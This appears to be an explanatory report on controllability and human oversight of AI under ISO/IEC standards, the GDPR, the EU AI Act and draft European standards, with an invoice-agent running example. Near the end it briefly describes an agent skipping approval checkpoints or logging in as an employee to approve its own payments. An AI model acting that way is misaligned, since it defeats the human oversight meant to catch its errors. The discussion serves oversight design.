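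Kalman's definition would be too demanding for most AI products. Nobody needs to be able to steer an invoice agent into every possible state, such as one where it pays each bill twice. Suppose B is (0, 1) instead. AB is then (0, 1.1), the rank is still 1, and the system still isn't controllable in Kalman's sense. But the controller can now keep the growing number small, while the other shrinks on its own to about a third of its size in ten steps. Control engineers call such a system stabilisable, which is enough for many purposes.

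For an AI system, the equivalent would be that every state it can reach has a path to a safe state. Someone could check this by hand for the invoice agent's six states, where only the out of control state has no such path through the agent's own controls. The check couldn't cover states that the designers haven't identified.

Control theory treats observability, the ability to work out a system's state from its outputs, as separate from controllability. ISO and IEC's first condition resembles observability and their second resembles a weak form of Kalman's controllability, but they call the combination "controllability". An engineer and an AI auditor could therefore run the same tests and disagree about whether a system is controllable.

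### Who controls, and what oversight needs

The specification "does not presuppose who or what is in charge of the controlling". A diagram in clause 6 shows the controller as a human figure, with a note that the figure need not represent a human. Leaving the controller unspecified makes sense because some systems act too fast for people to control, and a program that watches for duplicate payments can react faster than an employee. It also lets one document cover factory robots, vehicles and chatbots, whose controllers have little in common.

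But the definition's neutrality about the controller also leaves out most of what people debate about human control. The controller must be authorised, but the definition doesn't specify who grants the authorisation, what the controller must know or whether the controller must answer for the outcome.

The wording on whom control should protect changed somewhat between versions. ISO/IEC's proposal described controllability as supporting safety for "end-users", and the draft of late 2023 used "users" in the same place. The published text adds "other persons", which would include the invoice agent's suppliers, though under the definitions they still have no access to a control point.

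ISO and IEC also call controllability "a technical prerequisite of human oversight". A prerequisite may be far from sufficient, and other documents, including ISO/IEC 42105, which extends this one, cover the work of the people doing the overseeing. The claim holds for oversight of a running system by someone who is supposed to be able to stop it, but it is a little too broad. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) reports a distinction in which control requires both observation and the capacity for direct action, while oversight relies on indirect observation and may or may not lead to an intervention. On that view, an accountant who reviews last month's payments and recommends a lower spending limit is overseeing the invoice agent without using any of its control points.

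## Human involvement in European law, from the GDPR to Article 14 of the AI Act

When the invoice agent refuses a freelance translator's bill, the translator wants a person to look at it now. An accountant's review of last month's payments is little help. A 1995 EU directive already gave individuals some protection against decisions made by a machine alone. Disputes over its successor, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), have produced most of the European case law on when a human's part in a decision counts.

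### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the example of an online loan application that is refused automatically. A refused bill for €50 probably wouldn't qualify, but a refusal that cost the translator three months' income might.

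An organisation may still take such decisions if it needs them for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a human who does very little. Article 22 applies if a bank's software refuses loans by itself, but if an employee clicks "confirm" after each refusal, the bank can argue that a person made the decision and that Article 22 does not apply.

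The EU's data protection authorities said in joint guidelines, revised in February 2018, that an organisation can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The review must be more than a "token gesture", and the reviewer must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the software's result, with no real influence on it, doesn't count as human involvement.

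A reviewer's authority is fairly easy to check from a job description or computer permissions, but their influence on decisions is harder to check. A loan officer who confirms 400 refusals in an eight-hour day has an average of 72 seconds for each, and the guidelines don't specify how much time is enough. The officer's record of agreeing with the software doesn't show whether they have influence either, because a careful reviewer of a very accurate system would also agree nearly every time.

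### Uber's fraud team

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal faced this problem in April 2023. Uber had closed the accounts of drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software picked up signs of fraud. The drivers argued that these were automated decisions, which would entitle them to information about the logic involved. Uber replied that a specialist team in Kraków investigated the software's alerts and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account.

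A lower court had accepted Uber's explanation in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown its employees' role to be much more than symbolic. Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and nobody had talked to the drivers before closing their accounts.

The ruling depended on what Uber could prove, so a fraud team could still be a real check in another case. But it suggests that a company needs evidence of what its reviewers know and do. Requiring two signatures didn't help Uber, because two people can approve an alert as mechanically as one.

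### SCHUFA and the lender's decision

Sometimes one company runs the software and another makes the decision. In one case, a lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weighting of the factors secret. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ took the authority to court.

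SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The administrative court in Wiesbaden therefore asked the EU's Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22. In December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court ruled that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the Wiesbaden court, a poor score led to refusal in almost every case.

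The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could ask only the lender for an explanation, and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In February 2025, in a case about an Austrian customer who couldn't get a mobile phone contract, the Court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

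The SCHUFA ruling is sensible, but it awkwardly makes whether SCHUFA's own calculation falls under Article 22 depend on how its customers behave. The same score may be an automated decision at a bank whose staff simply follow it, but only advice at a bank whose staff genuinely weigh it against the applicant's circumstances. SCHUFA may not know which kind of bank it is dealing with. The Court also didn't specify how often a lender has to follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it.

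### The British test

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, and has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

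The Act puts into statute what EU regulators had put only in guidelines. But it also makes the test for human involvement matter less, because most British organisations may now take significant decisions automatically as long as they inform the person and allow them to comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. A company that adds a token reviewer in Britain is therefore mostly trying to avoid having to provide these safeguards, whereas in the EU it may be trying to avoid a prohibition on automated decisions.

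The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, had already said in its guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they have genuinely assessed its output, the ICO may treat their decisions as solely automated. This rule is better than a maximum rate of agreement because a careful reviewer of an accurate system can pass. The ICO placed the guidance under review when the Act became law.

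### Which systems the AI Act covers

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a competent reviewer's involvement can remove a decision from the rule's scope. But the AI Act's duty of human oversight depends on what a system is for, so adding a person doesn't remove the duty. The law firm Arthur Cox draws this point from the draft guidelines on high-risk systems: human involvement can't change a system's purpose or area of use, so it doesn't affect whether the system is high-risk.

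The Act's Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as scoring individuals' creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. Some systems in these areas are exempt if they do only minor tasks, but one that profiles individuals is always high-risk. Annex I covers AI in products that already need a third-party safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so the invoice agent normally falls outside Article 14, but its maker could bring it within scope through careless marketing. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly useful without consistently excluding high-risk uses, those uses count among its intended purposes. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. The company using the agent could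 also bring it within the Act by adapting it to rank job applicants, and would then take on a provider's duties.

These guidelines will not be binding even when final, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They cover only classification, and the European Commission plans separate guidelines on what providers and deployers of high-risk systems have to do.

### When the high-risk rules apply

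The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 because standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules now apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Once a provider has sold one unit in time, it can keep selling the same type and model. A bank could buy a loan-scoring system in 2028 that never had to meet Article 14, because the provider sold the first unit in November 2027. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

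The exemption may end soon for software that its maker keeps improving, depending on which updates count as significant. It would last longest for systems that nobody maintains, even though these are not the ones that need the least supervision.

The Omnibus changed where Articles 14 and 26 apply without amending either article. The Act's requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must write corresponding requirements into machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. For other Annex I products, the Commission can limit specific requirements, including human oversight, where product law already gives at least equal protection. Article 22 of the GDPR continues to apply, so a bank that automatically refuses loans must already comply with it.

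### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14(1) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that natural persons can oversee them effectively while they are in use. "Natural persons" means human beings, so a monitoring program, which can be a controller in the ISO sense, can't satisfy Article 14 by itself. The Commission's first draft was less clear. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) points out that the draft would have allowed the "user" to carry out oversight measures, and a user could be a company.

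Under paragraph 2, human oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. Oversight matters particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. The paragraph doesn't mention responsibility, the philosophers' main reason for wanting human control.

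Under paragraph 3, oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a maker of loan-scoring software might build a screen that shows the reasons for a low score and instruct the bank to have a second officer review borderline refusals.

Paragraph 4 sets out five abilities that the system must make possible for its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate".

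| What overseers must be able to do | What this could mean for a loan officer |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour | Knowing that scores are unreliable for recent immigrants, and noticing if refusals double overnight |
| Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what the system puts out | Knowing that colleagues have accepted scores that the file in front of them contradicted |
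| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 62 is a probability of repayment or a rank among applicants |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Granting a loan despite a low score |
| Intervene in the system, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state | Stopping the scoring, so that new applications wait for a person |

The requirement for the first ability became less demanding during the negotiations. The Commission wanted overseers to "fully understand" the system. Parliament preferred a sufficient understanding, and the final text requires a proper understanding of the relevant capacities and limitations. The change was realistic, since nobody, including the people who trained it, fully understands a large neural network.

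The second ability is surprisingly modest. Overseers must be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system, but people can be aware of a bias and still not resist it. Experiments are needed to find out whether warnings and explanations help people catch errors.

The final text also changed the stop function, which must now bring the system to a halt in a safe state, because simply switching a system off could sometimes be fatal. Griesel and Matschak give the example of a system that monitors a patient's vital signs during an operation. Parliament had wanted a further exception for cases in which human interference would increase the risk or worsen the system's performance. The negotiators dropped it, which Griesel and Matschak find hard to understand given the medical examples.

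They have a point about emergencies, but the exception would have been easy to abuse. A provider could have argued that its system outperforms people on average, so interference worsens performance. The overseer would then have lost the stop function in the unusual cases it exists for. Designers can instead address the medical problem with a safe state. For example, a smart insulin pump could stop adjusting doses and continue with a fixed dose set by a doctor.

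### Two people for remote biometric identification

Paragraph 5 applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by comparing camera images with a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national legislators can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception could remove much of the rule's value.

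The word "separately" is important. Suppose a system produces 1,000 false matches and each verifier wrongly confirms one in ten. If their errors are independent, the first verifier confirms 100 false matches and the second confirms 10 of those. If the second verifier always follows the first, all 100 get through. Even verifiers who work separately may make the same mistake when two people look very alike, so the true figure would probably be between 10 and 100.

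Under the Act's recitals, the person operating the system can be one of the two, and it may be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically. A log can show that two people pressed a button, and perhaps how long each took, but not that either of them compared the faces.

### The deployer's duty to provide people

A provider can design a system's screen and stop button, but the deployer, such as a bank, chooses the people who use them. Article 26 therefore requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the instructions for use and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed creates a serious risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

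"Competence" and "authority" also appear in the 2018 test for the GDPR, but the consequences of lacking them differ. A bank whose reviewers lack them has taken a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, which may still be lawful if the applicant consented. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the bank has breached a duty even if the applicant consented.

The Omnibus weakened a more general duty on training. Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support this knowledge, but need not guarantee any individual's level. A bank still can't use untrained overseers for high-risk systems, because Article 26 requires competent people.

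### What does "effectively overseen" require?

The phrase has at least two plausible meanings: that overseers have what they need to catch errors, including information, tools and a way to intervene, or that they actually catch enough of them. A loan-scoring system could give overseers all five abilities, and they might still miss most wrong refusals, perhaps because they are tired or trust the score too much.

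The wording mostly supports the first reading, since it requires that people "can" oversee systems and that overseers be "enabled" to do various things. But "effectively" would add very little if results didn't matter, and it is hard to see how oversight could minimise a risk without ever changing an outcome. The second reading seems closer to the purpose in paragraph 2. It would require providers to test their systems with real overseers, which is much more expensive than adding a button.

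According to Griesel and Matschak, the Act leaves unclear how many qualified people a deployer needs for oversight, whether it may outsource that work, and whether someone has to watch the system in real time. They worked from the provisional text of early 2024, but its main provisions on oversight remain in the final Act. The Commission's 2020 white paper on AI had mentioned stronger options, such as requiring a person to review an output before it takes effect, but Article 14 doesn't generally require this.

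The number of overseers can greatly affect how carefully each decision is reviewed. If a bank's system proposes 1,200 refusals a day, three officers working eight hours each would have 72 seconds per refusal. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the bank needs 200 hours of work a day, or 25 officers. The bank could claim with either team that it had assigned competent people with authority. With three officers, it might still argue that they have enough "support" if they review only borderline cases, and the Act gives no clear way to decide whether that is proportionate.

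Griesel and Matschak also criticise the proportionality test because the Act doesn't explain terms such as "appropriate" and "context". They argue that overseers should generally face demanding requirements, because every system under Article 14 already counts as high-risk. That seems right, but a bank couldn't use it to decide whether to hire three officers or 25. It is also unclear whether a provider can offer weaker oversight if it does more than the Act requires in another area, such as testing.

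A law that covers both exam marking and surgery has to be somewhat flexible. The Act leaves the details to guidelines and harmonised standards, including a draft European standard on oversight. The Omnibus extended the Commission's task of writing guidelines to cover Article 26 as well as Article 14, but it set no deadline for that part. Until the standards and guidelines are finished, providers have only unofficial help. A non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency recommends stricter checks and governance where people can exercise less oversight (AESIA, 2025).

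### Who answers when oversight fails?

Suppose the scoring system treats a missing income figure as zero. It proposes a refusal, the screen doesn't show that the figure is missing, and the loan officer confirms the refusal after 72 seconds. The provider may have breached Article 14 by designing a screen that prevented the officer from interpreting the score, and the bank may have breached Article 26 by giving the officer too little training or time.

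The provider can argue that its instructions told officers to check the original file, and the bank can reply that it relied on a screen that looked complete. Griesel and Matschak observe that a deployer always depends on the provider's preparatory work, and that a provider that chooses the wrong measures directly limits what the deployer can oversee. Yet the Act only requires providers to give "due consideration" to their customers' knowledge and experience in their designs, which Griesel and Matschak think is easy to satisfy. AESIA places final responsibility on the people in both organisations who are responsible for the system, but this doesn't settle how to divide it between them.

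Two authorities may have to resolve this. If the provider also built the general-purpose AI model the system runs on, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises the provider, while a national authority supervises the bank. Either company could be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. The Act sets no fine for the loan officer personally, which seems fair if the bank allowed the officer only 72 seconds.

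A fine does not compensate the applicant who was refused the loan, and the Act creates no right to compensation. It does let people complain to an authority and, for many high-risk decisions, ask the deployer to explain the system's role. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only for harm such as injury, damaged property or lost data. The applicant would probably have to rely on the GDPR or national law, and show that the refusal caused a loss. If the officer's review was only a token gesture, the applicant could also argue that Article 22 of the GDPR applied to the decision.

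## Standards for human oversight, 2023 to 2026

ISO/IEC TS 8200, the specification on controllability, would help an inspector test whether a loan officer's override button works. But the button may work perfectly even if the officer has only 72 seconds for each refusal, and Article 14 of the AI Act also concerns the officer who has to use it and the applicant whom a wrong refusal would harm. Committees have therefore been working since 2023 on two further documents, an international guide (ISO/IEC 42105) and a European draft standard (prEN 18229-3).

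### What the Commission asked for

In May 2023, before the EU AI Act was final, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards in ten areas, including human oversight. It replaced this request in June 2025 because the text of the Act had changed and the work was running late. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), set a deadline of 31 August, about ten weeks later, which CEN and CENELEC missed.

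The human oversight section of the Commission's request is two sentences long and mainly requires the standards to cover every element of Article 14. Elsewhere, the request refers to sector-specific requirements in this section, but the section contains none. The Commission may have deleted them and forgotten to remove the cross-reference. The committee therefore had to work out for itself whether oversight differs between, for example, a loan system and a surgical robot.

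Under the request's general conditions, the standards must help to eliminate or minimise risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Where applicable, they must include objectively verifiable test methods and criteria. They may build on ISO and IEC texts only if the definitions and objectives of those texts are consistent with the Act.

TS 8200 doesn't meet that last condition by itself, because its controller can be a program and its definition of a safe state doesn't specify whose wishes count.

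The committee also could not simply tell providers to follow TS 8200. Under the request, it cannot claim that a clause covers legal requirements if the clause merely refers to another standard that addresses them. The committee could still use the specification's terms, since the request encourages using international terms that fit the Act.

The JRC, the Commission's research service, wanted a standard to set clear requirements on how a provider selects oversight measures, builds them and tests whether they reduce the risks. It didn't expect the standard to prescribe the right measures for every system.

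*Recital 73* of the Act calls for human oversight measures that, where appropriate, ensure the system responds to its human operator, which is close to controllability, and has built-in constraints it can't override. For example, a spending limit that the invoice agent can't raise protects the company at night when nobody is logged in. The recital also calls for mechanisms that help overseers decide "if, when and how" to intervene. A pause button gives them a way to intervene but doesn't help them decide whether or when to use it.

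Under the request, the committee must reflect the state of the art, defined as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest research. This is easier to do for stop functions, which engineers have built into machines for generations, than for keeping a person alert while a system makes a long run of correct decisions.

### ISO/IEC 42105, a guide without requirements

SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, has been working on a guide to human oversight since 2023. The guide reached the draft International Standard stage on 24 November 2025, when a twelve-week ballot began. In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed it as under development.

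According to its scope, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) gives guidance on "human control and monitoring of AI systems", which it calls human oversight. It extends TS 8200, applies to all types of organisations and covers a system's whole life cycle.

A program that halts the invoice agent without human involvement does not count as human oversight, although it could support that oversight by alerting the employee.

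It is less clear whether "control and monitoring" means that oversight always needs both. An accountant who reads last month's payment log monitors the agent but doesn't control it. Read literally, the phrase would make the accountant's work only part of oversight, but the European draft treats retrospective review as an oversight measure in its own right.

As an International Standard, the guide would need broader agreement than TS 8200, which is only a Technical Specification. But the guide offers guidance, as its title indicates, while TS 8200 has a clause of requirements. The guide can recommend that a company give its overseers enough time, but a company that gives them 72 seconds wouldn't be breaking a requirement. In the JRC's view, a document of this kind can't give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

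Guidance can still have some force. A hospital could make the recommendations binding on its supplier by writing them into a contract, and a court might treat them as evidence of good practice. CEN and CENELEC could also adopt the guide as a European standard without giving it any legal effect under the Act. In early 2026 they were considering this for ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce.

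SC 42 may develop another document, ISO/IEC 25880, with requirements for organisations in which people and AI systems work as teams. ETUC reported a ballot, open until 20 April 2026, on whether to start work on it.

### How oversight got its own European draft

JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, at first covered logging, transparency and human oversight in a single draft. Its working group dealt with the last disputed comments in January 2026 and sent the text to the Commission. In March, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the Serbian standards register, listed a separate part on transparency and oversight. By the end of May, oversight had its own part, prEN 18229-3.

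One advantage of splitting the draft is that arguments over oversight no longer delay the rules on logging, which went out for public comment on 28 May. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published the oversight draft on 30 July (BSI, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026), and the German standards body DIN published it on 7 August. The German comment period ended on 7 October.

This stage, called the enquiry, is also a vote by the national standards bodies. Under the exceptional measures that CEN-CENELEC adopted in October 2025, a draft that passes can go to publication without the usual second vote. That saves time, but the enquiry is then a national body's last chance to vote the text down.

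A draft that fails the enquiry can still become a standard. The quality management draft failed in January 2026 and attracted 1,288 comments, according to ETUC. The committee scheduled a five-day meeting to work through the objections and published the standard in July. It gained legal effect in October, about eight and a half months after the enquiry closed. At the same pace, the oversight standard would gain legal effect in late June 2027, about five months before the main high-risk rules apply.

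That may be optimistic. The catalogue entry for the logging part, which is two months ahead, lists a publication date of 30 May 2027. The Commission's request, as adopted, expires on 28 February 2027, so the request may need an extension.

### The reaction timeframe

Human oversight is the longest clause in DIN's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), at about 13 pages according to the published contents list. The clause opens with objectives and then covers risk scenarios, the reaction timeframe and the selection of measures.

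This is a sensible order, because the time available largely determines which measures can work. A person can prevent a harm only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

Suppose the bank lets the company cancel a payment within an hour. The employee notices a suspicious payment after 20 minutes, spends ten minutes checking it and needs one minute to cancel it. That takes 31 minutes in total, so the employee can stop the payment in time. If the bank transfers money instantly, the employee can't stop that payment, however good the cancel button is, and can only prevent later ones.

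TS 8200 also covers time, but mostly as part of the cost of control. A reaction timeframe has to include the time the person takes, which in this example is 30 of the 31 minutes.

### Three kinds of oversight measure

Retrospective review, which takes place after the system has acted, suits harms that build up slowly or can be put right. For example, a scoring system might gradually refuse more applicants from one district. A bank that checks its refusals every month would notice the trend and could reopen the cases, but the review would do little for an applicant who had lost a house because of a refusal three weeks earlier.

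Human oversight also depends on records. CEN's logging draft, *AI trustworthiness framework*, would require systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life cycle. If a harm is irreversible, the provider would have to ensure that the logs last until someone can identify and attribute the harm. These provisions use "shall", so they are requirements, and they would give investigators some of the traceability that the September 2026 text on autonomous weapons lost.

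The logging draft also shows whom the European standards are meant to protect. It defines harm as damage to people's health or "interference with fundamental rights", whether or not the person affected knows about it. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these. An applicant denied a loan because of a biased score could therefore suffer harm without learning of the bias. If a company lost €10,000 to a fraudster, that probably wouldn't count as harm. The definition comes from the draft on risk management, and the request requires common terms, so the oversight draft very likely uses it too.

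With alert-triggered intervention, a person steps in only after an alert. This makes much better use of people's time than watching everything, but it fails without warning when the system doesn't detect its own mistake. An invoice agent that mistakes a forged bill for a genuine one has no reason to raise an alert. A separate monitor would help if it checked for different signs, such as a supplier's new bank account.

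Too many alerts can be as bad as too few. If the agent flags 5 per cent of its 2,000 daily invoices and each flagged invoice takes five minutes to check, the employee has 500 minutes of work, more than an eight-hour day. At 10 per cent, two people couldn't keep up. The draft has a subclause on "overload and conflict", presumably for problems like this, and another on reviewing who has which oversight duties.

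Continuous monitoring means someone watches the system while it runs. It may be the only option when harm can occur within seconds or minutes and no alarm is reliable enough. It is also expensive, and it assumes that people can stay attentive for hours while almost nothing goes wrong.

Sometimes an AI system acts too quickly for a person to intervene, and the draft has a subclause on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". Diplomats faced the same problem of speed with air defence. An obvious substitute for real-time intervention is to combine built-in limits, like those described in Recital 73 of the EU AI Act, with a review afterwards.

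Providers may try to excuse a lack of human oversight by claiming it is infeasible. An invoice agent that makes 400 payments a minute is too fast for anyone to check, but the provider chose that speed, and the suppliers it pays can usually wait an hour for their money. A good standard would require a provider that claims infeasibility to show that slowing the system down would defeat its purpose. Otherwise, a provider could reduce its oversight duties by making its product faster.

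None of the three headings obviously covers prior approval, where the system waits for a person to agree before it acts. A request for approval could count as an alert, but a system may carry on if nobody responds to an ordinary alert, whereas one that needs approval keeps waiting. This omission is consistent with Article 14, which doesn't generally require a person to approve outputs before they take effect.

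### How the draft corresponds to Article 14

An annex sets out which parts of the Act the draft covers. The following table compares the Act with the headings in the contents list.

| Article 14 | Related headings in the draft |
|---|---|
| Paragraph 2: prevent or minimise risks | Risk scenarios; reaction timeframe; overload and conflict |
| Paragraph 3: proportionate measures by the provider, the deployer or both | The three kinds of measure; deployer-implemented measures |
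| Paragraph 4: understand and monitor the system | Continuous monitoring; training material |
| Paragraph 4: remain aware of automation bias | Awareness of automation bias; testing for it |
| Paragraph 4: interpret the output | Output interpretation support |
| Paragraph 4: not use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Disregard; override; reverse |
| Paragraph 4: intervene or stop the system in a safe state | Alert-triggered intervention; safe state transition |
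| Paragraph 5: two people confirm a biometric match | Requirements for remote biometric identification |

The match is close, although the choice not to use the system at all has no heading of its own. That choice may depend more on the deployer than on the provider, because a loan officer can't work without the software if the bank has abolished the old procedure, whatever the interface allows.

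### Disregard, override, reverse and stop

The intervention functions sound alike, but in ordinary usage they take effect at different moments and fail for different reasons.

A loan officer disregards a score by ignoring it and deciding from the applicant's file. This needs no special button, but the officer can't do it if the form won't move to the next page until the officer accepts the score.

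To override the system, the officer replaces its refusal with an approval. The rest of the bank's software then has to use the officer's decision. If the system recalculates every score overnight and restores the refusal, the applicant is still refused, even though the override appeared to work on the screen.

Reversing an output happens after it has had an effect. For example, the bank withdraws a refusal it has already sent and corrects any records that depended on it. Some effects cannot be reversed, so a designer may need to delay them. If the invoice agent sent four payments a minute and the bank held each for an hour, 240 payments could be cancelled at any time during a steady run, but every honest supplier would wait an hour longer.

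The European draft comes closest to TS 8200's states and control points in its treatment of the transition to a safe state. This transition acts on the whole system rather than on a single output. For example, a bank might override one strange score, but it should stop the system if all the scores from one branch look strange.

### Automation bias and the deployer's part

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. The draft standard appears to go further, because it has separate subclauses on awareness and on testing. A provider can satisfy an awareness requirement with a paragraph in the manual, but a test could show that people who read the paragraph still accept wrong scores.

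The test is unlikely to be very detailed, though. Both subclauses begin on page 21 of the draft, as does the next topic, interpreting outputs, while biometric identification gets more than two pages. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on whether oversight works. A subclause this short could let providers choose something close to a checklist.

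The draft may help divide responsibility between the provider and the deployer, a question the Act leaves open. It has subclauses on when a provider may rely on measures that the deployer carries out, and on "limitations on residual risk", which presumably limit how much risk a provider can leave for deployers to manage. Without such a limit, the provider of a loan-scoring system could keep a misleading screen and add an instruction to check every file by hand.

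The provider would also have to tell the deployer what competencies its overseers need. In February 2026, the German electrical engineering association VDE expected the standard to cover such requirements in the instructions for use. If the instructions specified ten minutes and a trained credit analyst for each refusal, a bank that allowed 72 seconds would find it much harder to claim it had followed them.

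For remote biometric identification, the draft has subclauses on preventing the system from releasing unreviewed matches and on keeping reviewers independent. The logging draft has a subclause on recording who took part in the review.

### Human checkpoints for AI agents

An AI agent can take many actions between one instruction and the next, so a review of its final output may come too late. Frameworks written for agents therefore put more weight on prior approval. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI. In it, the authority asks organisations to limit in advance what an agent can do and to define checkpoints at which a person must approve the next action, particularly if that action is high-stakes or irreversible. The authority also warns about automation bias and recommends checking whether human oversight remains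 effective.

Payments are usually hard to reverse, so a strict reading would require a checkpoint before each of the invoice agent's 2,000 payments. In an eight-hour day, the employee would have 14.4 seconds for each and would end up approving them by reflex. The company would do better to require approval only for new suppliers, changed bank details and unusually large bills. If 60 invoices a day met these conditions, the employee would have eight minutes for each.

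A fraudster can evade selective checkpoints by splitting one large bill into several small ones. If the agent itself judges which bills are unusual enough to need approval, it will also skip the checkpoint when it has misunderstood the bill. It is safer to enforce the rule in the payment software, where the agent can't override it.

In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. In a related concept paper, NIST sought public comment on how to link an agent's identity to a person's, so that the person can authorise the agent's actions. Human approval checkpoints depend on the answer. If an invoice agent can log in as an employee, it can approve its own payments, and the log will record them as approved by a human.

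## Tests of whether people can use the control they are given

The ISO standard that carmakers use, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (usually known as ISO 26262), defines controllability as the ability of drivers and other people nearby to avoid harm when one of the vehicle's electrical or electronic systems goes wrong. The standard first appeared in 2011 and covers these systems in mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. An engineer can't establish controllability by examining the car alone, because a fault that most drivers could correct may be too much for someone who is tired or new to driving.

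### The share of drivers who could cope

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 rate each hazard, such as steering that suddenly pulls a car to the left on a motorway, for the severity of the likely injuries (S0 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter (E0 to E4), and controllability (C0 to C3). Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the definition of C2, under which "90% or more" of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm. The usual figure for C1 is 99 per cent.

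A table in the standard converts the three grades into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. The level depends on the sum of the grades. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Hazards with a grade of zero need no ASIL. A sudden pull on a motorway could kill people (S3), and motorway driving is common (E4), so the level depends on how many drivers could hold the car in its lane.

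| Grade | People who can usually avoid harm | Level for an S3, E4 hazard |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Practically everyone | None |
| C1 | 99 per cent or more | B (3 + 4 + 1 = 8) |
| C2 | 90 to 99 per cent | C (3 + 4 + 2 = 9) |
| C3 | Fewer than 90 per cent | D (3 + 4 + 3 = 10) |

A higher level means more work for the maker. For example, the standard's calculations of the probability of hardware failure apply only at level B and above, according to EE World Online.

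The better people can cope with a fault, the less the standard requires of the electronics. This is reasonable, but it creates an incentive to overestimate drivers. *Agonising Over ASILS* (2018) identifies controllability as the critical factor in the rating and argues that it is unclear how to gather evidence for a grade. The standard lists example situations with the behaviour that would avoid harm, but these examples don't show how many drivers would behave that way.

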